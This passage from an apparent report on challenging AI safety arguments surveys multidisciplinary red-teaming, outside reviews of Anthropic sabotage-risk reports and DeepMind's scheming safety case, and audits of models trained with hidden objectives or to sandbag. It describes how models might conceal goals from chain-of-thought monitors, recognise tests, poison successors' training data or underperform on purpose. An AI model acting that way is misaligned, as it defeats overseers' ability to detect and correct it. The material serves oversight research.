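Björn Regnell, Per Runeson and Thomas Thelin tested that possibility more directly in 2000. They gave 30 students the same kind of task, with ten reading from each of three viewpoints. The groups did not differ significantly in how many faults they found, how fast they found them, or which ones they found. If readers with different viewpoints find the same faults, a team that combines viewpoints finds no more faults than a team of the same size with one viewpoint.

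The two results don't necessarily conflict. Basili's team showed that the whole method can work better than ordinary reading, while Regnell and his colleagues looked for a benefit from mixing viewpoints alone and found none. But neither experiment is a good test of mixing real specialists. A student assigned to read as a tester for an afternoon still knows what the other students know. Nielsen's double specialists had worked with telephone systems, and they noticed problems that an instruction to "think like a caller" might not have revealed. Similarly, in the research on devil's advocates, assigned disagreement changed listeners' thinking less than real disagreement did.

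For an AI company, asking someone to take on a specialist's role is probably a poor replacement for including the specialist. A machine-learning engineer told to consider human factors may ask whether approvers get tired, but she is less likely to know how quickly their attention drops or how to measure it.

### Several teams, one hazard analysis

Hazard analysis resembles a safety review more closely than inspecting a telephone menu does. Researchers have asked more than one team to analyse the same plant or process several times. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a European project called ASSURANCE, in which seven teams analysed the risks of one ammonia storage facility. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the teams worked independently, and one aim was to explain discrepancies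 by examining each team's methods, models and assumptions.

Hospitals have used a similar design with failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team goes through a process in advance and lists the ways it could fail. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams of mixed professions at a British hospital that each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, used two teams of pharmacists at a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka to analyse how the hospital dispensed medicines.

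None of these studies isolates the effect of discipline. Both British teams were mixed, and both Sri Lankan teams came from one profession. Comparing the two hospitals would not help, because they analysed different processes. ASSURANCE was designed to study uncertainty in risk analysis, not to compare mixed teams with single-discipline ones.

Two teams with the same expertise will still produce different lists of risks, so a difference between lists does not by itself show that the teams had different expertise. Suppose a process has 100 possible failures, all equally hard to find, and two teams of pharmacists each find half of them. By chance alone, they will have about 25 failures in common, so about half of each team's list will be missing from the other's.

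Researchers would need several teams of each kind to measure the effect of discipline. They could then check whether a pharmacist-only team's list differs more from a mixed team's list than from another pharmacist-only team's. With only two teams, they can't separate the effect of profession from the effect of the particular people on each team.

Two teams can still help a company estimate how many failures it has missed. If each team finds 50 failures and 25 are the same, each has found half of the other's list. This suggests that each has also found half of all the failures, which would make 100 in total, with 25 still unknown. That estimate will be too low if the teams share a blind spot, so two teams from different disciplines would give a better estimate than two from the same one.

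Shebl and colleagues also compared the analysis with incidents that hospital staff had reported, what researchers saw when they watched the work, and the opinions of other professionals. Safety teams could use a similar test. Staff don't notice or report every incident, but their reports can reveal a failure that every team overlooked, which comparing the teams' lists can't do.

### Clinicians and engineers test ChatGPT

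Mixed teams have also red-teamed AI models, in the narrow sense of probing them for harmful behaviour. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at Stanford with 80 participants, including doctors, medical and engineering students, and computer scientists. The organisers seated at least one clinical and one technical expert at every table. The participants wrote requests that a doctor might realistically make, such as summarising a patient's notes or recommending a treatment.

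The researchers ran 376 of these requests through four versions of ChatGPT, including one released after the workshop. Six medical students checked the answers, with two judging each one and another deciding when they disagreed. They rated 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate. About half of these contained false or misleading information, a third showed bias, and others could have harmed patients or exposed private data.

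Several of the faults would have been hard for an engineer to recognise. One set of notes mentioned that a patient was on "SCDs", devices that squeeze the legs to prevent blood clots, but the model wrote that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent clots. A computer scientist who didn't know the abbreviation would probably have accepted that answer. In other cases, the model cited real but irrelevant papers to support its medical advice, and someone had to read and understand the papers to discover this.

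Chang and colleagues noticed that people with medical training suggested realistic and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants knew more about how to test a model's limits. The researchers credit this mix of backgrounds with part of the workshop's success. But every table was mixed, so they couldn't compare mixed teams with teams of only doctors or only engineers. Their account makes the benefit plausible but doesn't show how large it was, or whether it was greater than the benefit of having 80 people in the room.

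The 20.1% figure is not evidence on this point either. It measures how often ChatGPT gave bad answers to a particular set of difficult requests, and it would change with the difficulty of those requests, whatever the team members' professions. It also describes models from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to how current ones perform.

A systematic review, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, makes a stronger claim for mixed teams. It covers seven studies that used red-teaming, and says that combining clinicians, computer scientists, bioethicists and others made the search for weaknesses more comprehensive. That claim implies a comparison with less mixed teams, but the Stanford workshop, one of the studies the review discusses, made no such comparison.

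The workshop also shows that members of a mixed team can disagree about what counts as a fault. Chang and colleagues report that participants from different fields had different ideas of an appropriate answer, so they had six independent reviewers, all medical students, check everything. This made the standard more consistent, but it may have given less weight to problems that an engineer would have considered serious.

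### How to separate discipline from headcount

Of these studies, the experiments on reading software documents best separate the effect of different viewpoints from the effect of more reviewers, but they tested assigned viewpoints instead of real specialisms. Nielsen compared groups of known size and showed that specialists in different fields notice different problems, but each group contained only one type of evaluator. Knight and Leveson showed that people with similar knowledge make the same mistakes even when they work separately, so adding more of the same kind of reviewer may help less than expected. They did not test whether people from another discipline would do better.

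A company could fill this gap for its own reviews with an experiment like the suggested test of premortems. Five technical and five human-factors reviewers would each spend the same amount of time alone with an old safety argument whose faults the company now knows, and list their doubts. The company could then combine the lists into teams of five on paper, as Nielsen did. The ten lists would give one all-technical team, 25 teams with four technical reviewers and one human-factors reviewer, and 100 teams with three and two. Every team would have the same number of members and the same total reading time, so neither could explain a consistent difference between the teams.

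People from both disciplines should help to list the known faults and rate how serious each one is. Otherwise, the experiment would repeat the problem with Nielsen's 16 usability problems. The company should also repeat the experiment with other reviewers and other arguments, because one unusually good human-factors specialist would belong to five of the 25 teams and 40 of the 100, enough to raise the average for both kinds of team.

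Pooling reviewers' separate lists leaves out discussion, and a mixed team may lose some of its advantage when it meets. In the invented example, the team with one human-factors reviewer finds 80 faults, but about 28 of them are on her list alone. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups often neglected facts that only one member knew. If her four technical colleagues ignore half of those 28 faults, the team's total falls from 80 to about 66. The company should therefore also have some of the teams meet to agree on a final list, and then count how many of each specialist's findings remain.

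## What have outside reviewers of AI safety arguments found?

Since 2025, several outside reviewers have published criticisms of AI companies' safety arguments. These reviews show what the reviewers objected to, what the developer changed, and whether anyone came to a different view of the risk. Most are by METR and concern Anthropic. The main exception is a review of Google DeepMind's published safety case for one of its Gemini models. Nobody has a list of the faults in a real safety argument, so these reviewers can't be scored by how many they found, as participants could be in some of the experiments on mixed teams.

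### An answer that changed when METR asked again

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a practice version of the affirmative case about misalignment that its policy would require for more capable models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether Claude Opus 4 might act on misaligned aims in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. They examined nine ways it could happen, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors, and relied on three general claims:

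- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks when it works on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

METR began its official review on 20 August and published it on 28 October as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its staff read the full report, including the passages Anthropic removed from the public version, and saw sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. They also listed the assumptions their assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one.

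One of these assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic relies on this text to detect bad intentions. But if training penalises a model whenever it writes down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

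This is the clearest success in any of the reviews. Anthropic revised parts of the report, and Bowman and colleagues say their work with the reviewers also supported changes in training meant to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. METR achieved this by recognising which statement the argument depended on and asking what evidence supported it, which did not require knowing the right answer.

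Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether they would describe the facts the same way. It had done only one such interview by publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with part of the reasoning. Bowman and colleagues had argued that Opus 4 could hardly conceal a deceptive motive everywhere, because it would have to plan the concealment without writing anything down. METR answered that concealment might not take any planning, because a model could learn in training not to mention a goal. It might also learn in training to recognise tests, without ever writing that it was being tested. METR still thought this was unlikely to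 lead to serious sabotage, because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

### From 23 issues to 12

METR sorted its criticisms by severity. An earlier version of its review contained six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version contains three significant and nine minor. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the totals don't show how many of the original problems Anthropic fixed. If four of the 12 were new, for example, then 15 of the original 23 were gone, even though the total fell by only 11.

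An issue can also disappear because the developer ran a new experiment, narrowed a claim, or added a sentence to explain what it meant. People might learn more about the model from the experiment, but the added sentence only clarifies the report.

The number of issues also depends on how the reviewer divides them up. Two of METR's three significant issues rest largely on the same concern, that Opus 4 might conceal something without reasoning about it in writing. One issue applies this concern to hidden goals and the other to the model's ability to recognise tests, so another reviewer could have listed them as one issue. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of certain kinds of sabotage, such as interfering with safety research. METR thought current models might be capable of some of these if a company took no precautions.

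METR defined a significant issue as one that creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the report's main conclusion. It classed issues that do affect the conclusion as "critical", and it listed none. The total could therefore have fallen from 12 to zero without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

### What the internal critics added

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, also reviewed the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the team's review. According to Bowman and colleagues, both this team and METR accepted the risk estimate, doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and suggested improvements for later reports. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the two reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

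The outside reviewer, METR, reached a conclusion no more alarming than that of the internal reviewers, who did not simply approve their colleagues' work. But their agreement is not independent confirmation, because METR received a draft of the internal review shortly after starting its own. Any overlap between the faults they listed might have come from METR reading that draft, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many faults both reviews missed.

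Anthropic had good reason to share the draft, since it could direct METR to the points that worried people who knew the system well. Anthropic could keep this benefit and still get a fair comparison by withholding the internal review until the outside reviewers had submitted their own first list.

### Misbehaviour that the tests had missed

Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR reviewed it in March. For this review, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the Stress-Testing team's criticism, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

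METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again thought that several supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. METR knew of some instances of mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. These did little harm, but METR suspected that there might be similar behaviour that nobody had detected. It was also concerned that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests.

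METR's agreement rested partly on evidence from outside the report. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would otherwise have been less confident. Safe use is reasonable but limited evidence, as safe flights were for the space shuttle. Successful sabotage might leave no obvious sign, and incidents can go unnoticed for months, as some did in Anthropic's security tests.

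Anthropic revised the report during the review. METR published separate reviews of the February version and the revised version of 3 March, and referred readers to the first. Two reviews are a better record than a count of issues, because readers can compare them and see which criticisms Anthropic addressed in the revision. In October 2025, METR published only its final list and gave the earlier totals in a footnote.

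### A survey of sixteen people

METR gave its harshest verdict in May 2026, on the section about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. AI systems that could do research without people might speed up the development of dangerous technologies. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company.

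The evidence for that claim was thin. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, the way Anthropic had framed the survey, and the coarse choice of answers. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't replace a junior researcher, as many as 17% of their colleagues might think it can (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not solve the more basic problem that people may misjudge what AI does for their work. METR's *Featured Research* page reports that in a survey of 349 technical workers, the median worker thought AI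 tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and published the report without noticing. Using 15 answers instead of 16 would raise the estimate only from 17% to 18%. Unlike most of the other issues in these reviews, this was a plain error that anyone with the survey data could confirm.

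Another objection, to the argument's logic, was that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could make research much faster long before then. For example, a company whose researchers each work twice as fast with AI hasn't replaced any of them, yet it may reach a dangerous ability in half the time.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to the report's evidence. The review was most useful for showing that Anthropic could not safely rely on the survey method for a more capable model, even though it had probably given the right answer for this one.

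Anthropic planned to revise the section, and METR reviewed the planned changes as well. The company's case still rested primarily on the survey.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR returned to the subject with much better data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

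The main public evidence is a single score that combines the results of many tests. Anthropic adapted it from an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR analysed the data in other ways, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The ratio also depends on the earlier period, and METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The tests might also exaggerate the improvement, because they contain tasks that are easy to grade, while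 real research is often hard to grade.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal polls, some of Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's survey in May.

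Anthropic had already published lower figures, but they do not all measure the same thing:

| Source | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | A minimum for the speedup |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | The acceleration without the newest unreleased models |
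| METR, November | 1.9 | Growth in test scores since October 2025, including unreleased models |

The figure from the September system card comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It is compatible with METR's estimate, because 1.9 is also "at least 1.5". One is a minimum and the other a best estimate, and "speedup" could refer to rising test scores or to the pace of research work. The Haiku figure is easier to compare with METR's. Infobae reports that METR attributed its higher figure to including data from new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

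The August statement was about the effect of AI alone, while METR's estimate covers all causes. If the pace of improvement doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled its pace, even though METR had found that the overall pace had doubled.

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2, and although the company thought this more likely to be too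 high than too low, it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A reader of the public version might reasonably have imagined 1.3, so the report could mislead even if every number in it was accurate.

The wording matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. He also reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

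Outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement, which accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check and says that Anthropic will publish its own analysis. His agreement somewhat supports METR's finding, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to concede that its public report had understated the pace.

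### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

The six reviewers who examined Google DeepMind's safety case had to work almost entirely from published documents, whereas METR could ask Anthropic's staff questions. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers spent about four person-months on the work and published it in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

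Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way, and its argument had two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a top human expert.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, according to DeepMind's tests.

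If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. The argument is simple because the model needs to fail only one set of tests. But if the first statement is false, and a model can cause severe harm without much stealth, its poor results on the stealth tests no longer show that it is safe.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues looked for cases of great harm without anyone hiding what they were doing. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system made a mistake that the ordinary checks did not stop.

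CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its safety case, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. DeepMind could also object that accidents are different from scheming, because a scheming model would have to avoid detection before it caused harm. But if the ordinary checks missed a harmful change made by mistake, they might also miss the same change made deliberately by a model. At the least, DeepMind needed better evidence that ordinary oversight would prevent severe harm, because the reviewers found that it had relied mainly on an intuitive comparison with human employees.

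Their three counter-cases attacked different parts of the safety case:

- **The tests cannot support the claim.** DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best, and had tested a narrow range of tasks. It was also unclear whether the results would hold for a model with extra tools or a long memory.
- **Human oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed.** AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people can check. Many copies of a model may make the same mistake at once. The people who check them get tired, trust the machine too much, or run out of time.
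- **Testing the product is not enough.** In aviation and nuclear power, companies also have to show that they have sound procedures and a sound organisation. DeepMind had offered evidence only about the model.

The reviewers thought DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the conclusion DeepMind wanted to draw, that Gemini lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same judgement about situational awareness.

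The reviewers say they found grounds for rejecting the safety case very early. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have stopped there and asked for what was missing, including a full analysis of how harm might happen and a model of the system. Instead, they had to produce substitutes themselves. Their later work added detailed arguments and evidence, but such work may be unnecessary when reviewers can send a weak case back to the developer.

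The lack of contact also makes the findings harder to interpret. For example, DeepMind said that the safety case applied to "internal deployment" but didn't specify which teams would use Gemini or who would oversee it. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android, so the risk could vary greatly depending on the answer. Without contact, METR couldn't tell whether DeepMind had never worked this out, which would be a serious fault, or had an answer and left it out of the paper.

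The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision. Many of the gaps they listed would be normal in a research paper. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and being unusually open about possible weaknesses.

### Issues raised and risks confirmed

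These reviewers showed that some arguments were weaker than they looked, but none showed that a model was more likely to cause a catastrophe than its developer had believed. An argument can be weak even when its conclusion is true, as METR decided in May. A long list of issues may also reflect a careful reviewer, a demanding standard or an unfinished draft.

Reviewers' repeated agreement that the risk was low is also hard to interpret. METR's main reason for agreeing in 2025 was that Opus 4 was not very capable. If a model can't carry out a complicated plan, most competent reviewers will agree that it is unlikely to carry out a catastrophic one. Readers therefore can't tell from METR's agreement whether it would recognise a dangerous model whose developer had written a persuasive report.

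It is hard to measure what the reviews added because nobody assigned some risk reports to outside reviewers and others to an extra month of internal work. Anthropic might have discovered the pressure on the chain of thought by itself, although it had already given a different answer. There is good evidence that the review led to this discovery, because METR's request, the new investigation and the changed answer followed one another closely. It is much harder to tell whether ordinary editing would have removed the minor issues.

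These reviews could give too favourable a picture of the industry. Anthropic invited METR to review its work, and DeepMind chose to publish its safety case, but developers with worse arguments may be less willing to do either. The reviews are also a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic's reports received the most criticism partly because reviewers saw so much of them.

### Audits with a planted flaw

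Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating a fault themselves and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They gave it invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to pursue high scores by exploiting these supposed quirks, even when that made its answers worse for the user.

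Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, using methods that included searching the training data and studying the model's internal workings. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and failed. Because the researchers knew the objective, they could check whether each team's answer was correct, not just whether the team had raised good points.

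Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. A company using such an agent would therefore know that a clean result from one attempt is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. METR could not give a comparable figure for its own reviews.

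Anthropic used these audits as evidence in its pilot sabotage report, and METR objected that they were too easy. The planted behaviour was broad, common, easy to trigger and surprising. METR wanted to know whether the auditors would catch rare or subtle misalignment, and thought that their success in spotting a quirk involving chocolate in recipes was weak evidence that they could.

A harder exercise supports METR's caution. In late 2025, researchers led by the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of a game in which one team prepared five models, some honest and some that had learned to hide their abilities by doing badly on certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell which models were deceptive. Some of the deceptive models imitated a weaker model so well that their answers did not reveal the deception. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes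 improved the honest models too, so the second team risked accusing an honest model.

The honest models are important to that design because they show how often auditors report a fault that isn't there. Marks and colleagues couldn't measure this because the one model they asked their teams to investigate did have a hidden objective. The same question arises for reviews of risk reports. METR listed 12 issues in its published 2025 review, and nobody knows how many it would have listed for a report whose reasoning was sound.

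These audits test how well people investigate models, which is a different skill from criticising an argument. A company could adapt the idea by planting errors in a draft risk report, such as a missing survey answer counted as a "no", and removing them before anyone uses the report to make a decision. Suppose reviewers find eight of ten planted errors and 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 15 real errors and the reviewers have missed three. If real errors are only half as easy to find, there are about 30 and the reviewers have missed 18.

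## How independent must the challengers be?

METR could question Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic invited it to. A reviewer can be free of one kind of pressure from a company and still be exposed to another, so independence is easier to judge as five separate questions: who does the work, who pays, who appoints the reviewers, who controls what they see, and who controls what they publish.

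### Five parts that can come apart

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was partly independent. METR worked without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A consultancy could be in the opposite position, paid by the company but free to publish what it likes.

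The table compares four kinds of challenger as they usually work in AI.

| | Internal challenge team | Visiting reviewer | Embedded evaluator | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Employees who did not write the argument | Outsiders, for days or weeks | Outsiders working inside the company, often for months | Public officials |
| Who pays | The company | The company or the reviewer's own funders | The company or the evaluator's own funders | Taxpayers |
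| Who appoints | The company | Usually the company | The company | The government |
| Who controls access | The company, which usually allows a lot | The company, request by request | The company, which may allow nearly as much as for staff | The company, unless a law compels it |
| Who controls publication | The company | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The government, within any secrecy agreement |

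An internal team can raise an objection at any time, but its members' salaries and promotions depend on the company they criticise. Outside reviewers are more independent. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of the model, though they still saw only what the company gave them.

A government body is independent of the company, which neither pays nor appoints its staff, and it may know things that no company does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, thinks outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. But access can depend on the company's consent. OpenAI works with the US and British government institutes under voluntary agreements, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Governments also have interests of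 their own. In October 2026, the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American companies from giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. The institute's independence from the companies did not get it early access while the block lasted.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the strongest evidence that such arrangements change what reviewers report. Certain industrial plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid her directly, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

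The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system for two years. For the other, they made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
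- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings, and the auditors knew that this would happen.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report pollution as within the limit when it was above it. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the plants that had polluted most, which the regulator was also most likely to punish.

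Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system, so a lack of skill can't explain the false readings.

The trial shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Central payment might achieve little if plants could still choose their auditors, since a lenient auditor would get more work. The repeat checks may have mattered most, because they let someone catch a false reading.

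Those checks are also the hardest part to copy in AI, because nobody can measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is "very low" the way an engineer can return to a chimney and measure the smoke again. A second team could recheck some of the facts behind that judgement, such as how many people answered a survey or whether a test environment was connected to the internet. It could check a random sample of the statements in a risk report, without telling the first team which ones.

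Random assignment would be difficult too. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of advanced models, and that these organisations specialise in different areas. A lottery might send biosecurity experts to study whether a model deceives its developers. The effect may also be smaller than it was in Gujarat, where auditors were falsifying readings on a large scale. METR, by contrast, has publicly criticised a company that invited it in.

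### The adviser to the Nimrod safety case

A reviewer can be independent of the people who wrote a safety case and still fail to examine it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

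The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for it no later than the year before the fire. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had also hired another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser. BAE Systems presented the work as finished with more than 40% of the hazards still open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ went along with the project team's acceptance of the safety case without properly reading BAE's reports or checking BAE's work. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

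QinetiQ had not built the Nimrod or written its safety argument. Its client was the project team, which wanted the job finished, rather than BAE Systems, which wrote the argument. Haddon-Cave considered QinetiQ too lax and too compliant with the project team's wishes. He also found a widespread belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. An AI company that hires an outside evaluator combines the roles of BAE Systems and the project team, because it writes the safety argument and also wants it accepted.

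An adviser who opened the reports could have seen at the time how many hazards were unresolved. Being formally independent gave QinetiQ no reason to read them, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew that somebody might check their work.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

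Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An auditor with a second, larger contract risks losing more than the audit fee if it upsets the client. Koivula and Tlaie also warn about assessors who own shares in an AI company or later take a job there. Either could affect a reviewer even if their employer receives no fee.

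None of this shows that Faculty's judgement is biased. Accenture also has a reputation with other clients to protect, and its agreement with Anthropic lets it work for other developers. But readers of Faculty's reports will find it hard to tell whether a finding is favourable because the evidence supports it or because Faculty was being tactful.

Paying evaluators from a common fund would make their fees depend less on what they find. Anthropic wants the money to come from the state or from pooled funds in the long run, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early model from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. An inspector who also insures a boiler has a good reason to look for faults, because the insurer pays if it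 explodes. Nobody insures AI companies against catastrophe on that scale, so evaluators paid from a common fund would still lack this incentive.

### What an evaluator can see from inside

Close access is valuable because some questions can't be answered from outside the company. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less. The improvement could be real, or the model could have learned in training to avoid detection. METR argued that evaluators can't tell which by testing a finished model shortly before release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

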